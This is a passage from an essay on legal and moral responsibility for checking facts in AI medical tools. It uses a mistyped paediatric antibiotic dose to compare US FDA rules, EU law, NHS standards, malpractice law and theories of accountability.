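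The first drop in Sagan's figures, from 75% to 60%, looks realistic for checking. In the Berlin control-room experiment, people fully checked 78% of the chambers when alone and 59% with a partner. But the experiment had no teams of three or more, so we can't use it to tell which column is right for larger teams. Including hard claims, which all three columns leave out, would lower the figures for every team of two or more.

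An extra component can also do damage. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of an aircraft engine that sometimes fails by catching fire and destroying the others. He assumes this happens in 40% of engine failures. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in 1,000. Per 1,000 flights, a plane with one engine would then crash once, a plane with two about 0.8 times and a plane with three about 1.2 times. The third engine increases the risk of a destructive fire by more than it reduces the risk of losing all power.

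AI layers can spoil right answers because they rewrite what they check. A model that shortens an answer could drop the words "per day" from a correct dose. CORA's advice led physicians to abandon 23 right answers, although it corrected many more wrong ones. Before adding a layer, a hospital should find out how many right answers the layer spoils as well as how many errors it catches.

Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's guards. In the simulation, adding guards made security worse when failures spread through the whole force, and more so when guards relied on one another. This shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions, but not whether real guards behave that way.

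Sagan also warned that people take bigger risks when they believe they have a backup. He applied this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after launching in unusually cold weather. Each joint in the booster rockets had two rubber seals, and engineers worried that the cold would affect the first. Four senior managers at the company that made the boosters dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them about the second seal. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch or on the organisation's rules, but the managers did count on two seals when the cold had stiffened both, leaving much less protection. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it shortened appointments because its AI tool now gives two references for every dose, when both may depend on the same mistyped table.

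## What regulators and courts require of each layer

A hospital that shortens appointments because its AI tool gives references is relying on somebody to have checked them. As of December 2026, hardly anyone in the antibiotic's chain has a legal duty to compare the dose with evidence. Companies mostly have to document and test their products, and doctors have to take reasonable care. Even if everyone complies, the child could still get three times the right dose. In American federal courts, by contrast, a lawyer who signs a filing has to answer for what it cites.

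### Four conditions for escaping US device rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016, Congress removed some software for clinicians from the definition of a device, in a law called the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
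2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records, peer-reviewed studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not rely primarily on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current reading of these conditions. FDA issued it on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier, which had itself replaced guidance from 2022. Critics said the 2022 guidance imposed conditions that Congress had not written, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA's guidance isn't binding, but companies plan around it.

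The search box on the children's ward would probably qualify. It processes text rather than scans, it draws on published studies, and the doctor using it can open the paper. It might not meet condition 3, because the FDA thinks software that gives one specific treatment instruction does more than support a decision. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic.

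In its account of condition 2, the FDA counts peer-reviewed studies and guidelines as medical information, along with anything "similarly independently verified and validated as accurate". The word "similarly" implies that someone has already independently checked the accuracy of peer-reviewed studies. But the referees who read the antibiotic paper asked about its statistics and never compared the dose with the trial protocol.

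The FDA is lenient with some software only if that software uses "well-understood and accepted sources", which generally include peer-reviewed literature. The bixonimania preprints would not meet that description, but the Cureus paper that cited them apparently would have until its retraction.

In a footnote more useful for the antibiotic, the FDA says that software recommending how to use a prescription drug should keep its information current, show its source and let users get the latest version. For drug interaction warnings, the FDA suggests a direct link to a source such as DailyMed, a government site that holds drug labels. A vendor that did the same for doses would link users directly to the right evidence, if the label gives a dose for children.

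### A review that nobody has to make

Condition 4 depends on what the vendor intends and what the software makes possible. Suppose the vendor shows the antibiotic paper beside the dose and describes in plain language how the software works and how it was tested. A doctor could review all this, so the software meets the condition. It is then not a device, and the vendor doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. The doctor trusts the hospital's choice of product, reads the dose and prescribes it.

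Congress left such software unregulated because a professional could review its advice. But the vendor doesn't have to find out whether anyone does, and the exemption applies even if nobody opens a source.

The FDA warns in its guidance that automation bias gets worse when people have to act urgently. For that reason, software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet condition 4. In its examples of software that does meet it, the agency expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or studies behind the advice. This expectation is about the intended user, and a doctor can still use a product designed for unhurried questions when she has to treat a very sick child urgently.

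Some developers may need to run usability tests to find out whether their software meets the condition. These tests can show that clinicians are able to find and understand the basis for a recommendation, but not that they will do so when they are busy and have already asked the software many questions.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Doctors have always used textbooks and journals that the FDA never approved, and they would lose a lot if every searchable reference needed the agency's permission. Congress also let the health secretary return a type of software to regulation after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But many people read the same textbook page over the years and can notice and report a wrong dose, while an AI tool writes a new answer for each question that often only one doctor sees.

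### Chatbots that answer patients

The exemption covers only advice to professionals. According to the FDA's guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. A chatbot that tells a parent how much antibiotic to give seems to meet that definition.

In practice, the FDA has left general chatbots alone. In January 2026, its then commissioner, Marty Makary, said of products like ChatGPT and Google that simply provide information, "We're not going to outrun that lion." He added that the FDA would not shut down a product over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns, as quoted in MeriTalk's *FDA issues AI guidance for wearables, decision support tools*.

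Whether a chatbot is legally a medical device depends on its intended use. OpenAI made ChatGPT Health available to American adults on 23 July 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026) and says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the FDA can look beyond this statement to the product's design and what its maker knows about how customers use it. In their view, diagnosis is part of the intended use if OpenAI knows that people ask for diagnoses and does not build in safeguards to stop them.

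The FDA has not adopted this view and has wide discretion over which products to pursue. The view is still a plausible reading of the agency's powers, and it would cover most chatbots that people ask about their health.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor policy. It leaves open which chatbots and other tools count as devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. For those that do, the FDA would judge risk by how strongly the software directs its user and how much harm a wrong answer could cause.

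The paper is clearer about who must do the testing. The company that makes the finished device must evaluate it, even if another company built the language model inside. The model's developer could voluntarily submit a file of information for device makers to cite, but this would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA acknowledges, in a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing. It asks whether closer monitoring after sale could make up for greater uncertainty beforehand.

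Groups representing doctors and hospitals replied that technology companies should be responsible for generative AI medical devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Comments closed on 19 October. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

### What malpractice law expects of the doctor

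A patient who sues an American doctor for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done.

The doctor who prescribed the antibiotic would probably lose such a case if the child was harmed. An expert witness could testify that a competent doctor checks an unfamiliar children's dose against the drug's label, and "the AI gave me a reference" would be a weak defence. The outcome is less clear when no label covers what the tool told the doctor. If most competent doctors would have relied on the tool, relying on it may meet the standard of care, and that standard could loosen as more doctors use such tools.

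Malpractice law also applies only after an injury. If a hundred children get the wrong dose and recover, no court will examine the error. A doctor's duty is to take reasonable care of her patient, which only sometimes includes checking a claim.

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs, and a patient may also argue that the hospital was careless in choosing or supervising the tool. Suing the vendor is harder. American courts disagree on whether software is a product under product liability law. Makers of drugs and devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient, and a vendor would presumably argue that it met its own duty by warning clinicians.

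Pharmacists come closer to having a duty to check the dose itself. Federal law requires states to have pharmacists screen outpatient prescriptions covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, for problems such as an incorrect dose. The requirement would not apply to a child on a hospital ward, although hospital pharmacists commonly review orders too.

When a patient acts on a chatbot's advice alone, there is no doctor to sue, and two lawsuits in California are testing what OpenAI owes such users. In May 2026, the family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had advised mixing drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). In July, a Florida pastor, Scott Winters, alleged that ChatGPT's recommendations delayed his treatment for a blood clot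 in the lung. He accuses OpenAI of negligence and of practising medicine without authorisation, according to MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis, Florida pastor alleges* (2026). Neither case has yet established what a court would require.

### European duties that start in 2028

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, such as hospitals. It also covers providers based outside the EU, such as American vendors (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body has to assess under the EU's device rules.

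| | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Provider | Manage risks, control the quality of data, reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and design the system so that people can oversee it |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions, give oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep its logs |

The rule on data comes closest to requiring a factual check. Data for training, validation and testing must be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". But the documents in a retrieval index are not obviously any of these, so the rule may not cover the antibiotic paper when the system retrieves it, which is the route that matters most. The oversight rules require providers to help the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias. A hospital must appoint someone suitable to oversee the system, but that person doesn't have to check each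 answer.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a hospital that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties. A company that supplies a model, tool or service for the system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. A provider could use that agreement to make a retrieval vendor check for retractions every day, but it could also sign an agreement that doesn't mention them.

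None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2027, as Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). High-risk AI in regulated products now has until 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out, and other high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

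The duties could be reduced before they take effect. Lawmakers kept AI medical devices in the high-risk group when they agreed on the delay, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. But in December 2025, the European Commission had separately proposed that the high-risk requirements not apply directly to these devices. Osborne Clarke describes the aim as a leaner and more uniform set of rules. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, also wants AI requirements placed in the device rules to avoid overlapping obligations.

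Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to give technical information about each model to companies that build on it, and to publish a summary of its training content. Neither duty includes checking whether that content is true.

For now, the main law for a medical AI tool in Europe is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. It has no exemption like the American one for advice that a doctor can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs assessment by an outside body, and its maker needs clinical evidence that it works. A simple document search is not a device, though, and as in the United States, whether software counts as one depends largely on the purpose its maker declares. The outside body assesses the product and the maker's procedures but does not check the dose in each paper.

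### When a wrong answer injures someone in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

Suppose a vendor launches the antibiotic tool in Europe in 2027 and a child is injured by the false dose. The parents would have to prove that the tool was defective, that the child suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm. The vendor could reply that its software worked perfectly and the paper was wrong. This is a serious argument, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product and that the rules should not cover the content of digital files. The parents could answer that they are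 suing over the software, and that people are entitled to expect that a tool that gives children's doses will check them against the drug's label. No court has yet had to decide between these arguments.

If the parents won, the vendor could not reduce what it owed them by arguing that the doctor should also have caught the error. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't. That gives vendors a reason to keep records of what they checked. The directive does not cover a doctor's own negligence, which falls under each country's law.

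### Two safety officers in England

England's health service comes closest to giving each organisation in the chain its own named person. According to NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards*, the Health and Social Care Act 2012 makes two standards mandatory, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. They cover decision-support systems as well as patient records.

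The maker has to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, as NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains. The hospital needs its own safety officer. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* requires the maker and the hospital each to do a risk assessment, so the maker can't do one for both.

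The maker and the hospital each keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm a patient and what the organisation has done about each. For the antibiotic tool, the maker could list "answer repeats an error in a published source" as a hazard and a daily comparison with drug labels as the safeguard. The hospital's officer could then ask to see the results of those comparisons.

The standards require a process for managing risk but leave the choice of safeguards largely to the maker and the hospital. The maker could write "clinician will verify the dose" in its log, while the hospital writes "supplier has validated the content" in its own. Both logs would be complete, even though neither organisation had agreed to check anything. The standards at least make this mistake visible to anyone who reads the two logs together.

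NHS England is reviewing both standards, partly to keep up with changes in technology. Its consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to the *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

### The lawyer who signs

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign, by name, most papers that lawyers file in American federal civil cases. By presenting a paper to the court, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have or are likely to have supporting evidence.

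The signer can't hand this duty to a colleague. In Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group (1989), the Supreme Court called it a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". Later changes to the rule made it easier to punish the firm as well, but the signer is still responsible for the paper.

In Mata v. Avianca (2023), an early case about citations invented by ChatGPT, one lawyer did the research with the chatbot, and a colleague at the same firm signed the brief without reading the cases. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. The colleague had trusted the researcher, much as a doctor trusts a hospital's choice of software, but that did not excuse him.

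Some judges have added a more specific requirement. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI in a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against a reliable legal source. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania ordered lawyers who used AI to disclose it and to certify that they had verified every citation. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a similar rule but dropped it in 2024 after lawyers objected. Critics of these orders are right that Rule 11 already covers careless citations, but lawyers signing a certificate must confirm one specific task when they file, while there is still time to do it.

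A doctor also signs her prescriptions, but her signature does not certify that she compared the dose with evidence. A lawyer's duty also differs in that it covers the sources the lawyer relies on, and a judge can punish a breach even if nobody was harmed. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up the citations, while a prescription has no opposing party to check it.

Assigning responsibility for a check does not ensure that anyone does it. In Lacey v. State Farm, lawyers at two firms had these duties and still filed false citations. But because the duties were already assigned, the special master knew whom to question and did not have to decide whether a database company or an AI developer should have caught the error.

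### Whether servers and data suppliers owe anyone a check

Preprint servers and journals generally have no legal duty to readers to check that a paper's findings are true. In the leading American case, Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones were safe to eat, and both then needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate. The judges worried that such a duty would discourage people from publishing ideas.

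They added that a publisher may choose to take on the duty. A preprint server that promises readers thorough checks therefore runs a slightly higher legal risk than one that promises none, which gives Preprints.org a reason to be careful about telling people they can use preprints "with confidence".

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects American servers, by generally preventing courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosting services do not have to monitor everything they store. They can become liable if they know about illegal content and leave it up, but a mistaken dose in a scientific paper isn't normally illegal.

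Researchers have a duty not to fabricate data, and American rules on federally funded research treat fabrication as misconduct. They exclude honest error, so they would not cover a researcher who mistakenly typed "per dose" instead of "per day".

A retrieval vendor's liability is harder to predict because the vendor supplies other people's papers, as a publisher does, but also selects a passage to answer a particular question. In the mushroom case, the judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. The judges suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. An AI tool that gives a dose seems more like a chart than an encyclopedia, and if courts agree, its vendor could be liable for a defect. Section 230 probably doesn't protect sentences the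 vendor's own model wrote, either.

### What a disclaimer achieves

Disclaimers have different effects in contracts, regulation and injury claims. A vendor's limit on damages may bind a clinician who accepts its terms. That limit would not ordinarily bind the family of the child on the ward, because the child never accepted those terms, but the vendor could still argue that it owed them no duty.

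Regulators treat a statement that a product is not for diagnosis as evidence of its intended use. The statement can help keep the product outside the medical device rules, but the FDA can also consider other evidence, such as design and marketing. If a vendor calls a tool educational in its terms but advertises it for bedside decisions, the terms and the advertising are conflicting evidence of its intended use.

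In an injury claim, a clear warning can support an argument that the user should not have relied on the answer. The Winters lawsuit may test this. According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, Winters alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician, but in later conversations dropped that advice and suggested specific drugs. If that is true, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that its warnings made his reliance unreasonable.

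Some disclaimers do not limit an injured person's claim. British businesses cannot use a contract or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by their negligence. Companies cannot contract out of the EU's new product liability rules either. In 1963, California's highest court refused to enforce a hospital form in which a patient had given up the right to sue for negligence.

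Even a valid disclaimer only changes who bears the loss.

### Duties from author to patient

This table lists the main duties in force in December 2026, except where it gives a later date. The last row is for comparison.

| Layer | Duty | Evidence required | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Not to fabricate data; honest error is not misconduct | Research records, if someone investigates | Employers and research funders |
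| Preprint server or journal | No general duty to check findings | None | Nobody, unless it promised more |
| Model developer | EU: inform companies that build on the model. US: no specific duty to check facts | Technical documents and a summary of training content | European Commission |
| Vendor exempt from US device rules | Make it possible for a clinician to review the basis of advice | Sources and a plain description of the method; no proof that anyone reads them | FDA, if the software does not really qualify |
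| Maker of a regulated device | Show that the finished device is safe and works | Tests and, where required, clinical evidence | FDA; in the EU, outside assessors and national authorities |
| Software maker in England | Assess and manage clinical risk | Safety documents and a named safety officer | NHS, mainly when buying software |
| Hospital in England | Make its own assessment of the same risks | Its own safety documents and safety officer | NHS |
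| Hospital in the EU | From August 2028: oversee and monitor high-risk AI | Logs and suitable people in charge | National authorities |
| Clinician | Take reasonable care of the patient | Usually expert testimony, after an injury | Courts and licensing boards |
| Patient or parent | No duty to check | None | Nobody |
| Lawyer signing a US federal filing | Make a reasonable inquiry into law and facts | A signature, and a certificate where the judge requires one | The judge |

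## Who should own factual checking

A lawyer who signs a federal filing is responsible for its citations, but nobody is responsible in that way for the antibiotic dose. Someone could own that check by making sure it happens and taking the blame if it doesn't. Choosing the owner is difficult, partly because so many people contribute to an error that the blame is spread among them after it harms a child.

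### Why blame scatters

Many officials contribute to each government decision, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. People usually blame whoever was in charge, or the whole organisation. Thompson argued that both distort responsibility, and proposed judging each person by what they caused and whether they acted voluntarily.

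In Lacey v. State Farm, Wilner sanctioned the two firms but no individual lawyer. Thompson's approach could have worked there, because the lawyers' sworn accounts showed fairly clearly what each of them had done. It works less well in the antibiotic case. People are usually excused for harm they cause in ignorance, and the referees, the vendor and the doctor didn't know the dose was wrong. That leaves the researcher, who made an honest typing mistake. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have checked, but nobody had settled whose job it was to check in this chain.

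AI may also create an accountability gap, where harm has occurred but no one can fairly or legally be held responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do, and so cannot be responsible for it. He thought society would have to accept the gap or stop using such machines, and that stopping was unrealistic.

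But people can be responsible for a known danger without predicting each accident. The law has long held keepers of tigers liable for maulings, whether or not they knew whom the tiger would attack. AI companies warn in their terms of use that some answers will be wrong. Matthias's argument also doesn't fit the antibiotic case well, because the system repeated its source, exactly as its designers intended.

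One person who had little control can also be blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but an operator who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. An Associated Press story headlined "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident" mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end.

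Elish also explains that, under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be blamed. The US exemption for medical software has a similar effect. The vendor complies by making the sources available, so if a doctor doesn't read them, the doctor appears to be at fault.

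Elish acknowledges limits to the idea. The operators at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse. And when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, because the technicians could not have known about the fault and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer. She writes about public perception rather than legal liability, and we can't tell from a few famous accidents how often operators are unfairly blamed. The doctor on the children's ward falls somewhere between the Three Mile Island operators and the Therac-25 technicians. She could have looked at the drug's label, so she deserves some blame, but much less than she would probably get.

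Cobbe, Veale and Singh applied the problem to AI supply chains in 2023, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). They used the term "accountability horizon" to mean that each organisation can see only a short way along the chain. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. Each organisation in a chain can add its own but can't see the others'. If a vendor told the model to state the limits of every source and a hospital then told it to keep answers under 50 words, the model might drop the warnings, and neither organisation would know why.

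This account rests on little evidence about real chains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* points out that researchers have theorised about the relationships between the organisations much more than they have documented them. How far an organisation can see along the chain is also partly its own choice, since a hospital, for example, can refuse to buy from a vendor that won't disclose its instructions.

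### Who could prevent the error most cheaply

One can ask beforehand who should have the duty to check facts, rather than asking afterwards who is to blame. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested placing the cost of an accident on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost.

American courts often judge negligence by a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost them less than the harm it would have prevented, allowing for the harm's probability:

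- burden of the precaution < probability of the accident × size of the loss

To apply this, a court has to estimate all three quantities. In *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of a Yale Law Journal article, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed an easier test, in which the court asks only which party was best placed to compare those costs and act on the result.

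They give an example of how a badly placed duty wastes money. Suppose an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5, and the victim could prevent it for $50. If the law denies compensation to a victim who could have prevented the accident, the injurer may do nothing and leave the victim to spend $50, $45 more than necessary.

Something similar happens when the terms of use leave checking to doctors. Say a vendor needs 15 minutes to compare the antibiotic paper with the drug's label, and a doctor needs three minutes to check the dose she is about to prescribe. Once more than five doctors have asked, their checks have taken more time in total than the vendor's would have, and if 200 ask, they spend ten hours between them.

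Calabresi and Hirschoff also explain why a warning doesn't automatically make the user the cheapest avoider. They imagine a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A user who knows this still can't tell whether he is that one, so the warning is of little use to him. The manufacturer could develop a safer product or a test that identifies the people at risk. A vendor's warning that answers may contain errors is just as hard to use, because the doctor can't tell from it which answer to distrust.

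Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, accepts the cheapest cost avoider as a useful simplification but criticizes Calabresi for not studying how accident law works in practice. He also objects that Calabresi treated accidents as having two parties. If a drunk driver with defective tyres hits someone, either sobriety or better tyres might have prevented the accident, and the victim can sue both the driver and the tyre maker. At least four parties might have prevented the antibiotic error. Calabresi and Hirschoff admit that the party that knows most isn't always the one best placed to act. For example, the antibiotic's researchers know the trial best, but they can't stop a search box from quoting their table.

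### Who could complete the check

Computer scientists have a different test, developed for networks. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, argue that some functions can be carried out completely only with information held by the programs at the two ends of a connection. The layers in between can offer a partial version, but only to save time or resources.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. The disk, the memory, the software or the network could each damage the file. To catch this, the receiving computer can read back the finished copy, calculate a checksum (a short number that depends on the whole file) and compare it with the original's. If the two don't match, the computers try again. This final check is simpler than making every step extremely reliable, and it is needed however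 good the network is, because the network can't detect damage that happens on the disk afterwards.

Saltzer and colleagues also describe a system at MIT in which computers called gateways connected several local networks. The system checked data each time it travelled from one gateway to the next. Programmers knew about these checks and assumed that the network was reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was stored inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and gradually corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

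Earlier checks still reduce repeated work. If a network loses one message in 100 and a file needs 100 messages, the whole file arrives only 37% of the time (0.99^100), so the computers would often have to start again. The early layers should therefore catch most errors, but they needn't be perfect.

Relying on the doctor at the end of the chain to do the factual check has two problems. A doctor who has seen a hundred good answers in a row is less likely to check the next one, whereas a computer recalculates its checksum every time. And if the doctor compares the AI's dose with the mistyped table, the check passes even though the dose is wrong. A checksum has the same limit, because it only shows that the copy matches the original, not that the original is correct.

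Saltzer and colleagues warn that their argument is "not an absolute rule" and that a designer has to identify the ends carefully. For the antibiotic, one end is the child and the other is the trial that showed what dose works, not the paper about it.

### The case for each candidate

Authors and publishers could stop a false claim before anyone else sees it. Alex Ruani, who researches misinformation at University College London, told Nature that "we're doomed" if the scientific process can't filter out material like the bixonimania preprints, Smithsonian magazine reported. The antibiotic's researchers have the protocol and could correct the dose in a minute. But preprint servers and journals would have to check an enormous number of papers, most of which will never affect anyone's treatment. Checking only papers that recommend a treatment or a dose would make the work manageable, though a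 check at publication can't account for later evidence.

The editors of Preprints.org would give factual checking to model developers. Academic support comes from *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which cites several economic studies that found developers tend to be the cheapest cost avoiders, increasingly so as models act more independently and developers know more about them than operators do. But it is about catastrophes, where the danger comes from the model itself. If a vendor supplies the antibiotic paper when the doctor asks, the developer may never see it. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) would hold the developer liable for the quality of its data, the developer and deployer jointly liable where users' data feeds back into the system, and the deployer primarily liable if it adapts an open model for its own purposes.

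Developers could reply that their models will soon check facts better than any person. They may be right, and a model that looks up the drug's label without being asked would already catch the antibiotic error. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) objects that a model can't detect errors it makes consistently, and that even perfect checking would leave nobody who understands the claim and accepts responsibility for using it. The first objection is weaker if the model consults outside evidence. The second is a reason for a person or company to own the check, even if software carries it out.

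Judged by cost, the retrieval vendor has the best claim to own factual checking. It holds the paper, knows how often doctors' questions bring it up, and can fix the entry once for everyone. The vendor also controls the index, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that liability for a failed layer should fall on whoever controls that layer, adding that naming a downstream company as the system's owner doesn't make it responsible for layers it can't control.

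Vendors can check facts without settling medical disputes, which they could fairly object to doing. If a new trial supports a higher dose than the label, a vendor can show the doctor both figures and say that they conflict. Always siding with the label would hide the new finding.

The other objection is that a free product can't fund many pharmacists. But if vendors had to pay more for errors, they would probably find cheaper ways to check. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in a survey of liability rules, explain that a company which must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to search for the best level of care itself. That reason weakens if the company pays for only part of the harm, as a vendor hopes to do by capping its liability at $100. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described owning software without being liable for it as one of four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer and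 colleagues (2022) revisited all four barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* and found that machine learning adds new difficulties.

The hospital decides how the parts fit together, and whoever does that can disable a safeguard without meaning to. Elish describes the Uber test car, a Volvo, that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had switched off the Volvo's safety features, including automatic braking, and with them on the car would probably have stopped. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) includes a test that considers each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy harm afterwards. A hospital also meets the second part of that test because it can pay for harm.

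The hospital may be less able to prevent harm, because it can't see the vendor's index or the developer's training data. If a thousand hospitals each checked the same paper, they would also waste a lot of pharmacists' time. Hospitals would do better to check what differs between them, such as whether the tool reads their own records correctly, and to demand evidence from the vendor about everything else.

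Clinicians and other users are nominally responsible for checking facts now. Jonathan Goodman and Mariam Rashid, social scientists at Cambridge, think users should embrace this role. In Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, they write that people can work out what to trust with enough caution and critical thinking, and they want schools to teach those skills more. The idea is appealing because users are the only people present for every answer. According to *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), workers in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses already treat AI output as a draft and check it before it leaves the firm, though the tools often don't supply the evidence they need to do so.

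Goodman and Rashid also supply the best evidence against their own view. At a public event, they had four speakers present research and asked the audience who was lying. The two honest speakers got the most votes. One described her team's radio health campaign, whose results seemed "too good to be true", and the other worked in galactic archaeology, a real branch of astronomy whose name sounded invented. The liars were an actor posing as a climate researcher and a scientist with falsified results. The audience misjudged the speakers even though they knew someone might be deceiving them and were trying hard to spot it.

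Goodman and Rashid answer that people can look things up in ordinary life, unlike in a game. That is true, but it means users need evidence and time more than suspicion. Doctors often lack the time, and a parent asking a chatbot at night may lack both.

A public body could check a claim once for everyone, and it has nothing to sell. Drug regulators already do this for the doses on official labels. Calabresi and Hirschoff mention, as a theoretical possibility, a much more ambitious agency that knows everything and orders people to take each worthwhile precaution. Posner's complaint that Calabresi treated government intervention as costless applies here. No agency could keep up with the medical literature, and many people would not want officials to decide which findings doctors can see. But a public body could maintain a free, machine-readable list of standard doses, including children's doses,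 which would make checking easier for everyone else.

### An invented disease and a dose for one child

The best owner depends on the claim. Bixonimania doesn't exist, no matter who asks about it, but the right dose of a drug can depend on the patient. Even if the antibiotic paper had no typing error and the tool correctly gave 67 mg three times a day for a 20 kg child, that could be too much for a child whose kidneys clear the drug slowly.

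| | Bixonimania | Dose for a child with a kidney problem |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Whether any doctor has ever seen the disease | The child's weight, kidney function and other drugs |
| Cheapest cost avoider | The retrieval vendor or chatbot company | The prescriber, with help from the hospital's records |
| Who can complete the check | Anyone who looks for the evidence | Only someone who knows about this child |

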